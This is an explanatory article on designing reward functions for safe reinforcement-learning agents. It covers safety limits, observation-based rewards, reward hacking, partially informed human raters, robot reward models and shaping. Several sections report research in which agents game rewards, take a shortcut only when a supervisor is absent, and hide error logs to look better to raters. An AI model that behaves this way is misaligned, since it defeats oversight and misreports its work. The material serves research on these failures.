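# Designing reward functions from observations for effective and safe reinforcement-learning agents

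## Rewards, observations and what "performant yet safe" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*, such as a factory for a robot arm, a road for a car or a conversation for a language model. After each action, a *reward function* turns some record of what happened into a single number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The designer has to supply the reward function but doesn't have to specify the right action for every situation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the method for problems where judging behaviour is easier than producing the best behaviour. Relying on a reward function is also a weakness, because training gives the agent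 no reason to respect anything the function leaves out.

### The agent loop

The environment's *state* is its full condition at a given moment, including anything that can't be seen. The agent receives part of that state as an *observation*, such as a camera image, a joint angle or the transcript of a chat so far. It then uses a rule called its *policy* to choose an action based on its observations. The environment moves to a new state, the reward function issues a reward, and the loop repeats. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

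An agent's observations may not reveal the full state of its environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives only the view straight ahead, perhaps blurred by sensor noise. An image of a door could come from many different places, and each may call for a different action, so many policies keep some memory of earlier observations. Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state, which gives the standard model of the field, the Markov decision process. A reward function that works from observations can likewise fail to distinguish states that look the same.

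Training aims at the total reward, not at the next one. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours speed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 then corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A crash six seconds (sixty steps) away would carry only about 5% of its undiscounted value, so an agent can be reckless simply because the harm lies beyond its horizon.

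Outcomes also depend on chance, so training maximises the *expected* return, the average over many episodes. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising a single expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) neither confirms nor refutes this, but specifies the requirements that goals must satisfy for it to be true. A designer who puts everything into one number is therefore assuming that their goals meet these requirements, which may be false.

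### Three routes past the lava

For example, suppose a robot stands on one side of a lava field and its goal lies on the other. It can take a short route of 4 steps with a 10% chance of falling in, take a long route of 10 steps with a 1% chance, or stop at once. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Each step subtracts 0.05, and this penalty applies to every step of the chosen route even if the robot falls, so we don't need to specify where it fell. There is no discounting.

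| Choice | Chance of reaching the goal | Charge for steps | Task return (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.90 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Long route | 0.99 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of this is *task reward*, the part of the reward given for doing the job. That includes the step penalty, which only encourages speed. No term in the reward refers to lava. A fall loses the agent the reward of 1 and has no other effect on the return, so an agent that learns well will take the short route and fall in one episode out of ten.

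Whether that is a mistake depends on what the lava represents, which does not change the three returns. If a fall means restarting a simulation, the agent has found the best available result, 0.70. If a fall destroys an expensive robot or injures somebody, most designers would want the long route, and some would rather the robot stayed where it was.

### What the designer wants and what the reward pays for

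The *performance measure* is what the designer actually wants, and the agent may never receive it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of test environments in which the agent trains on a visible reward function, while the experimenters judge the agent by a hidden performance function. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and many have a goal cell worth +50 and a penalty of 1 per step.

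In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The hidden measure counts net progress around the track, but an agent can collect just as much reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by racing. In the tomato garden, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of tomatoes that *look* watered. If the agent puts a bucket from one of the cells over its head, it sees every plant as watered and earns the maximum reward while the plants dry out. The boat race rewards the wrong event, whereas the tomato garden rewards something close to the right one but relies on observations that the agent can alter.

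In a third environment, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes. Crossing a certain tile shortens the path but lowers the reward by 30 points when the supervisor is there. The hidden measure subtracts 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. In these three environments, both reached high reward but did badly on the hidden measure. The agents moved back and forth over the arrows, wore the bucket, and took the short cut whenever the supervisor was away.

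One could object that the test is unfair, since no agent can be expected to follow a rule that nobody gave it. Leike and colleagues largely accept this about the algorithms, which did what they were built to do. But they reply that real designers leave things out too, and that a good agent should follow the spirit of an objective rather than the letter. Designers therefore can't rely on an ordinary algorithm to fill in what they forgot to put in the reward function.

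A bad outcome does not always mean the reward was bad, however. Leike and colleagues use *specification* problem for cases where the visible and hidden functions differ, and *robustness* problem for cases where they are identical and the agent still fails. In one of their robustness tests, which also uses lava, the agent learns to cross by a bridge, and the experimenters then shift the bridge by a single cell. Rainbow's average return in the shifted world was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, with some agents running straight at the lava. A better reward function would not obviously have helped, because this one already matched the performance measure. An agent that overcomes a robustness problem earns more reward, so training encourages it to do so. Training creates no such pressure to correct a faulty reward, so Leike and colleagues suggest that specification deserves higher priority.

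Their hidden functions measure safety and task success together, so an agent that does nothing is safe in these worlds but can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

### When high reward counts as hacking

*Reward hacking* means obtaining high reward in a way that does badly on the performance measure. Researchers have proposed more than one definition of how badly. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition, restated in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), compares the true reward with a proxy, the stand-in used in training. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies such that one scores strictly higher on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. This is a low bar, which the lava robot's reward meets as soon as the designer prefers the long route. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also points out that calling a pair hackable does not establish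 whether the trained policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a 2024 definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that sets a threshold for reward hacking. The proxy must be a reasonable target, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns a lower *true* return than the reference policy does. The reference might be the controller already in service, such as an old robot that mostly stays parked and only occasionally makes the trip. In that case, the new agent on the short route is hacking its reward only if the designer would rather have the old robot back. This test is more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent, but its result depends on the choice of reference policy.

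For language models, the proxy reward comes from human annotations, labels produced by another AI, or programs that check answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward hacking typically means that a model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted, and the proxy and real quality tend to rise together early in training. A designer who watches only the reward would therefore miss the problem.

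### Cost, and what safety takes from the task

A designer can subtract harm from the task reward or measure it separately as a *cost*, a number that tracks harm or risk at each step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for getting from A to B quickly, with the constraint that it meet traffic safety standards. The suite itself contains simulated robots that move through clutter. By default, the cost is 1 on any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

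If a fall has a cost of 1 for the lava robot, the expected cost per episode is 0.10 for the short route, 0.01 for the long one and 0 for stopping. A *safety limit*, or cost budget, is the highest expected cost the designer will accept. The best permitted choice is the short route with a limit of 0.10, the long route with a limit of 0.05, and stopping with a limit of 0. "Performant yet safe" has a definite meaning only once the designer has picked a limit. It then describes a policy with the highest task return among those within the limit.

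The form of the limit matters as well as its size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on the expected amount of harm, on its probability, and on what may happen in each state. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit on expected cost suits wear and tear or a draining battery but not collisions, because no average number of collisions is acceptable. They require that the probability of *any* cost, at any time, be zero. The argument is persuasive when the job can be done at zero cost, but in the lava field it can't, so the strict rule leaves a robot that never moves.

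Plotting task return against cost for many policies shows the trade-off between them. The policies whose return or cost can't be improved without worsening the other form a curve called the *Pareto frontier*. All three lava options lie on it. A detour of 10 steps with a 10% risk would not, since it returns 0.40 at the same cost as the short route, which returns 0.70. Switching from the long route to the short one adds 0.21 to the return but causes nine more falls per hundred episodes. The designer has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

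Trained agents vary in much the same way. Wagner and colleagues ran a range of algorithms, each with a cost target of zero, on a successor to Safety Gym. The table shows results for four of them on a task where a simulated car must reach a series of goals among many hazards.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost per episode | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 8.5 | 89% |
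| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.29 | 16 | 75% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 66% |
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 | 15% |

The figures vary a lot between runs, so the difference between costs of 16 and 18 means little, but the overall pattern is clear. The safest agent on this list fails at the task, the most productive one is unsafe in 85% of its episodes, and none of the four reaches its target of zero.

Wagner and colleagues also report a "safe reward", which sets the return of any episode with a violation to zero before averaging. CUP's average return then falls from 6.1 to 0.93. The safe reward would still mislead as a single score, because the lava robot's short route would get 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 and its long route 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, so the riskier route would win again. Wagner and colleagues sensibly report the share of violation-free episodes alongside the safe reward.

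### Safe after training, or safe throughout

Every number so far describes a finished policy, but an agent that learns by trial and error can also do harm during training. OpenAI gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble widgets in a factory. At the start it knows nothing, so it may flail at random, which could hurt anyone standing nearby.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* has a version of this in which a robot that is not waterproof must walk to a goal on an island. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The environment supplied the distance to the nearest water at every step, but neither algorithm had a mechanism for using it as a constraint.

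A score for the final policy does not count such accidents. Suppose the lava robot tries the short route for 1,000 episodes before it settles on the long one. The finished policy falls once in a hundred trips, but the robot has already fallen about a hundred times in training. Ray and colleagues therefore ask for the average return, the average cost per episode, and the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps taken. They concede that the last measure can hide large swings, since a run that alternates between very safe and very dangerous phases may have the same average as a steady one.

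Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting that contains any safety violations, and they measure only the safety of the deployed policy. This is reasonable wherever a faithful simulator exists. Ray and colleagues expected such simulators to be hard to build for systems that interact with people, so they expected training to move into the real world. The hundred falls that waste a little computing time in simulation would destroy a hundred robots there.

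## What a reward can judge from observations alone

In the tomato garden of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent with a bucket over its head sees the same thing as an agent whose tomatoes really are watered. A reward function that depends only on observations must give both agents the same reward. Increasing that reward doesn't help, because it increases equally for watering the tomatoes and for wearing the bucket. If wearing the bucket takes less work, training favours it.

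Let O(s) be the observation that state s produces. If a good state s and a faked state s′ have O(s) = O(s′), then r(O(s)) = r(O(s′)) for every reward function r. The harm this does depends on whether the agent can reach s′, and how easily.

### The blue-pixel argument

Alex Turner turned this into a general argument in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* (2019). For example, a designer who wants an agent to seek out blue objects might set its reward equal to the number of blue pixels in its camera image. But this reward depends only on the image, so the agent may get the most reward by putting a solid blue screen in front of the lens and leaving it there.

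Building the screen earns more than watching the ball only if the agent gives enough weight to future reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the image has 10,000 pixels and a blue ball fills 2,000 of them. The agent can watch the ball from now on, or spend 50 steps seeing no blue while it builds a screen that fills the whole image. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 2,000/(1 − 0.99) = 200,000 for the ball and 0.99⁵⁰ × 10,000/(1 − 0.99), or about 605,000, for the screen. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 20,000 for the ball and only about 515 for the screen. That is why Turner restricts the argument to agents that are farsighted and clever enough to find the best policy.

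The answer also depends on what the environment contains. If the agent has no means of making a screen, the same reward function produces an agent that looks at blue objects, as intended. A summary posted under the essay gives a similar example, in which a designer wants a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding blue in the camera image might work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but badly if it also has a brush and blue paint. Turner concludes that nobody can judge a reward function without knowing what the agent can do.

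A better judge of images would not remove the problem. Turner imagines a reward function that returns the verdict of a wise and moral person who has studied the image at length. That person still couldn't tell whether a black image reflects a good outcome, or whether a picture of people dying is real. Turner concludes that there may be *no* reward on single observations that makes most optimal policies desirable. He supports this with examples but does not prove it.

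Turner allows two main exceptions. First, if the agent observes the full state, some per-step reward makes a desirable policy the only optimal one, at least in a finite and deterministic environment. One reader asked whether such an agent would still show itself blue images. It would if the designer still rewarded blue, but the designer could now write a different reward that distinguishes the ball from the screen. The second exception is a reward based on whole histories, as when people compare recordings of an agent's behaviour, because a recording can show the agent building the screen. Turner thinks that basing the reward on the last few observations together is not enough unless the window is very long, though richer observations probably ease the difficulty.

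Turner's website now labels its copy of the essay, *against rewards over observations*, "No longer endorsed". *Reward is not the optimization target* develops the objection that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour rather than giving the agent a goal, and that the trained agent need not care about reward at all. On this view, training has not pushed an agent towards a blue screen it never encountered. This is a fair warning against inferring a trained agent's aims from the optimal policy. The ambiguity remains, though, because if the agent does try the screen, training will reinforce it at least as strongly as the ball.

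### Rewards on what happens inside the agent

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed computing the reward from the agent's internal model of the world instead of from its camera. An agent deciding whether to put on the bucket would predict the same dry tomatoes either way, so putting it on would not increase the reward. The designer would then have to find out which parts of the model represent good and bad states and, separately, make the model accurate.

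A sceptic in the thread asked whether the method could produce a machine that maximises the number of diamonds in the physical world, since the model would need a precise boundary around what people mean by a diamond. The proposer thought such a machine would make a great many diamonds but might, for example, count only diamond-shaped ones. Image classifiers show how a strong optimiser can exploit an imprecise boundary, because changes too small for a person to notice can change how they classify an image. The proposer hoped that progress on robust classifiers would carry over to this problem.

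In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the research literature is behaviorist. A behaviorist penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting *caught* lying, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. More sensors would catch more lies, but the reward would still be behaviorist.

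A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes's example is a fear of spiders. If the brain issued a negative reward only when a spider was in view, people would learn to escape it by closing their eyes. They stay afraid with their eyes closed because believing that a spider is nearby also triggers the negative reward. Byrnes suspects that human social drives, such as pride, work similarly, through simple circuits that respond to activity in the rest of the brain.

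Byrnes does not offer a finished design, and aims the argument mainly at a hypothetical AI with brain-like algorithms. Byrnes also warns that an agent whose motivations fit its reward function too closely will exploit the function's errors. A device that reads the agent's thoughts will also make errors, so basing the reward on those thoughts gives the designer more to observe but does not guarantee that the device reads them correctly.

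### When a per-step reward can express the goal

Turner's exception for histories leaves open when a designer needs them. A reward for each step is easier to compute and learn from. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals such a reward can express.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and distinguish two cases. For *subjective* goals, histories contain the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent could compute the reward itself. For *objective* goals, histories contain what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes, and the designer supplies the reward from outside.

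Their theorem has the same form in both cases. A per-step reward and a discount factor reproduce the preferences if and only if these five axioms hold:

1. *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: a designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which is better.
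4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The fifth is new, and it yields the familiar recursive form

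$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where t is the first step, h is the history that follows, u is the value of a history, and γ(t) is a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

Suppose a robot has to lay a place with one knife and one fork. After it puts down a knife, a fork is the better next item, but after a fork, a knife is better. The first step reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do, so the fifth axiom fails if the reward depends only on the item just placed. Adding a record of what is already on the table fixes this failure. Goals with a hard limit on expected cost can instead break the independence and continuity axioms.

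If the first four axioms hold and the fifth doesn't, a reward still exists, but it has to depend on the past. The reward for each step t is the change it makes to the value u of the history h so far: r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h). This supports Turner's exception, but the reward function may need a memory of everything that has happened, which a real agent or designer may not be able to keep.

The theorem can't restore information that the observations lack. In the subjective case, a real outcome and a fake with identical observations and actions are the same history, so neither can be preferred to the other. In the objective case, the designer can mount a second camera that shows the bucket and base the reward on what it shows, but any gain comes from the designer seeing more than the agent does.

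The result also depends on how Bowling and colleagues connect preferences over histories with preferences over policies. They prefer one policy to another if the first policy's histories are at least as good from some length onwards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the ranking may therefore swing back and forth for a long time before it settles. This rule suits long-run goals, but would be a strange choice for a designer who cares about accidents in the first week.

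### Human raters with a partial view

People who rate an agent's behaviour usually see a recording or a log, not the full state. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an algorithm learns a reward from these people but assumes they saw the full state. In their model, a rater looks at two sequences of observations, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to choose the one with the higher expected return under that belief. The algorithm therefore learns to score behaviour by how good it appears to the rater.

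Call the true return of a policy J and its apparent return J_obs. For each episode, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference.
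- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. The agent gives up real value to make a good impression.

Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons to learn from. Under these conditions, a policy that only appears optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that does not appear optimal. The assumption about raters is generous, since real people also make mistakes unrelated to their limited view.

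In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package, CUDA. The driver alone is worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully brings the total to 11, and failing brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes the concealment. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure. The table applies their formulas to two cases that differ in the chance of success and in how strongly the rater suspects that silence means a hidden failure.

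| Policy | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, hiding errors looks best to the rater, an example of deceptive inflation. A silent log appears to be worth −2, the average of 1 if no error was hidden and −5 if one was, while a visible failure is worth −4. With these rewards, honest logging looks better only if the rater puts the chance of concealment above 5/6.

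Making the rater more suspicious does not solve the problem, because it can lead to overjustification. In the second case, installing CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the suspicious rater penalizes silence so heavily that the agent attempts the installation anyway, just to show that it has nothing to hide.

These raters compare whole sequences, so Turner's exception for graded histories holds only if the history contains the evidence. Lang and colleagues also gave the algorithm an exact account of the rater's beliefs. In four small test cases where the ordinary method failed, this led to the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A learned reward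 can greatly overvalue success with suppression and still fit every answer the rater gives. In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about them do little damage when no such ambiguity remains.

### Vision-language models as judges of images

Robot designers increasingly use vision-language models, AI systems that take images or video along with text, to judge what a robot has done. The model receives a video of the robot and the robot's instruction, and returns a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model rated the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and people had checked the reference ratings used to grade the models.

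RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained for this task, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, by 0.91. GPT-5's error varied widely between sets of videos and was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another.

Existing robot videos mostly show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure for the training data. They paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out, and cut other videos short. Without these examples, the error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

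They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The robot trained with the more accurate reward model performed better. In simulation, too, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it.

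A reward model can score well on accuracy and raise an agent's success rate while also making a particular failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers and trained it with a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened the *wrong* drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. RoboReward 8B, the winner of Lee and colleagues' benchmark, did no better than Robometer. It raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

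Robometer had passed the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But in most of the failures little happened, which made them easy to score low. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀, with β setting the size of the penalty. The best policy then reweights the behaviour that π₀ already shows:

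$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where τ is one complete attempt. When training is gentle (β is large), a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes had a mean of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 overall, so both were bound to grow. The reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one for this to happen.

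This suggests a check for designers to run before training. The designer has the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, labels the outcomes, and sees whether any harmful kind of attempt scores above the attempts it could replace. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run used 5,040. It can catch only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

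In the drawer problem, unlike the blue screen, the model had the information it needed but failed to use it. Robometer receives eight frames from the attempt, and they show which drawer moved. A stricter threshold can help with some errors of judgement. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model answering yes or no declared success too often, and that counting only answers with more than 80% confidence cut the false positives substantially. A stricter threshold would do little for the drawer problem, because the wrong drawer scores almost as high as the right one.

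### Using the simulator during training

A simulator stores the full state, so during training it can supply what the camera misses, even if the finished agent will have only a camera. Luo and colleagues used this to repair their reward. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, because the drawer did not move in the new images.

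With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a similar one alone. The original reward raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, and the repaired one reduced it to zero. The repair also helped on a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials after training on the repaired reward, compared with 24.2% after training on the original. The repaired reward assumes that objects not mentioned in the instruction should stay put, which would be wrong for a task that requires moving something out of the way.

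Many training methods give hidden information to a *critic*, a network that is trained alongside the policy to predict the return. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state without biasing the updates to the policy. The full state is often unavailable even in training, and in the paper's experiments well-chosen partial signals did as well as the full state or better. But a better-informed critic still predicts the same reward, only more accurately, so if the reward is high for the bucket, the critic will learn to predict a high return for it.

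### Acting cautiously where no reward arrives

A designer may be able to judge outcomes correctly but not always be there to do it. A *monitored Markov decision process* describes this situation. Every action has a true reward, but the agent receives it only when some monitor is on, and otherwise receives a marker for "unknown". The unseen rewards still count towards the goal.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied a simulated robot that waters eight house plants. Its reward is 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one. In the first experiment, the robot could ask for monitoring to see these rewards, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. An agent that treated unknown rewards as zero kept asking all the time. An agent that discarded steps with unknown rewards asked whenever it watered a plant. A third agent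 learned to predict rewards from the steps where it had seen them, and used its predictions for the other steps. It soon stopped asking, and its return came close to the best possible.

In the next experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. Formally, no agent can solve this, since the rewards on the right could be anything. The agent with the learned predictor still watered the plants on both sides properly, because plants on the right look like plants on the left. Then Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half, where watering one loses 1 point. The agent had never seen cacti under monitoring, and it watered them about as often as it watered the plants.

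Their remedy is to train 500 reward predictors from different random starting points, so that their predictions match on familiar inputs but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. At each round of planning, the method draws N predictors at random and improves the policy against the average of the k most pessimistic. In the test, the robot saw ordinary plants and cacti where it was monitored, then encountered new kinds of plant where it was not. With a single predictor, it watered one new kind 4.0 times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants in the monitored half. With k = 1 and N = 10, that fell to 0.8 times per episode, while watering of ordinary plants in the unmonitored half rose by 16%.

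The method is cautious only where the predictors disagree. If all 500 make the same mistake about an unfamiliar plant, the most pessimistic of them will make it too. The method also assumes that every reward the agent receives is truthful. A robot that sees a false reward under monitoring, as in the tomato garden, will learn it and apply it in the rest of the house.

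## Rewarding progress without changing the task

A reward function can score every outcome correctly and still be hard to learn from. The simplest correct reward function for a navigation task gives a reward only when the agent reaches the goal. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it may take thousands of steps before it receives its first reward. Until then, the training signal doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

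Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, using a 9-by-9 grid where a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal. The agent has 324 steps to reach the goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. In the first 50,000 steps of training, 61% of episodes ended in the lava. After about 100,000 steps, most of the remaining failures were time-outs, and in 88% of the time-outs the agent never crossed the line. By then it had largely learned to avoid the lava, but it still often failed to find the gap.

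### A bonus that teaches circling

The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, extra reward that guides learning, such as a bonus for every step towards the goal. But an agent may be able to keep collecting this bonus without reaching the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards its goal learned to ride in circles. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that brought it nearer and received no penalty on the part that took it farther away.

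The same thing can happen on the lava map. Suppose the bonus is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, as a share of the starting distance. One step straight towards the goal earns about 0.118. Going back and forth between two cells takes six actions (forward, two turns, forward, two turns), so the agent can earn 0.118 every six steps indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. An agent that walks to the goal gets just under 1 for arriving and 1 in bonuses on the way, and discounting reduces both, so going back and forth can be the better policy.

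### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives each state a score, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward. To see why this works, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, its shaping rewards add up to

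$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right].$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives two sums:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t).$$

The first sum covers the states s₁ to s_T, and the second covers s₀ to the last state but one. Writing the end terms separately gives

$$\left[\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)+\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,\Phi(s_k)\right]-\left[\Phi(s_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,\Phi(s_k)\right].$$

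The sums in the two brackets are identical, so they cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the last state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. The agent can't influence that, so shaping adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy, and the best policy stays the best. An agent that circles forever also collects −Φ(s₀) in total, the same amount it would have collected by going to the goal.

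The best possible potential is the highest return obtainable from each state. With this potential, an optimal action earns a total reward of zero on average, and any other action earns less. A designer who already knew these returns would have little need to train an agent, but approximate potentials can also help. Ng and colleagues give methods for building them from distances and subgoals.

Shaping of this kind gives the agent a head start. Many algorithms estimate the return that will follow each state and action, called its *Q-value*. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for several such algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values and training on the task reward alone.

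### Conditions on the potential

The proof works only if the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. In an episode that ends, this requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) traces this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. Suppose a designer gives the wrong exit of a maze a potential of 5 because it is close to the right one. Leaving by the wrong exit then adds 5γᵀ to the return, and the agent may learn to prefer it. In a task that never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is *bounded*, meaning its values stay within fixed limits.

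Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when a time limit cuts an episode short. Müller and Kudenko want it to be zero there as well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential and accept a small error, at most about 4% of the largest potential when γ is 0.99 and the limit is 324 steps. Their choice avoids rewarding the agent for running out of time, which a reset to zero does when potentials are negative.

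The classical theorem also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that in many current systems the guidance changes as the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko note that later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but that Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold for these potentials.

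### What the converse does and does not rule out

The other half of the theorem is that a shaping reward of any other form may change the best policy, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process), in the words of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. So any other kind of bonus does damage in some environment, but not necessarily in the designer's.

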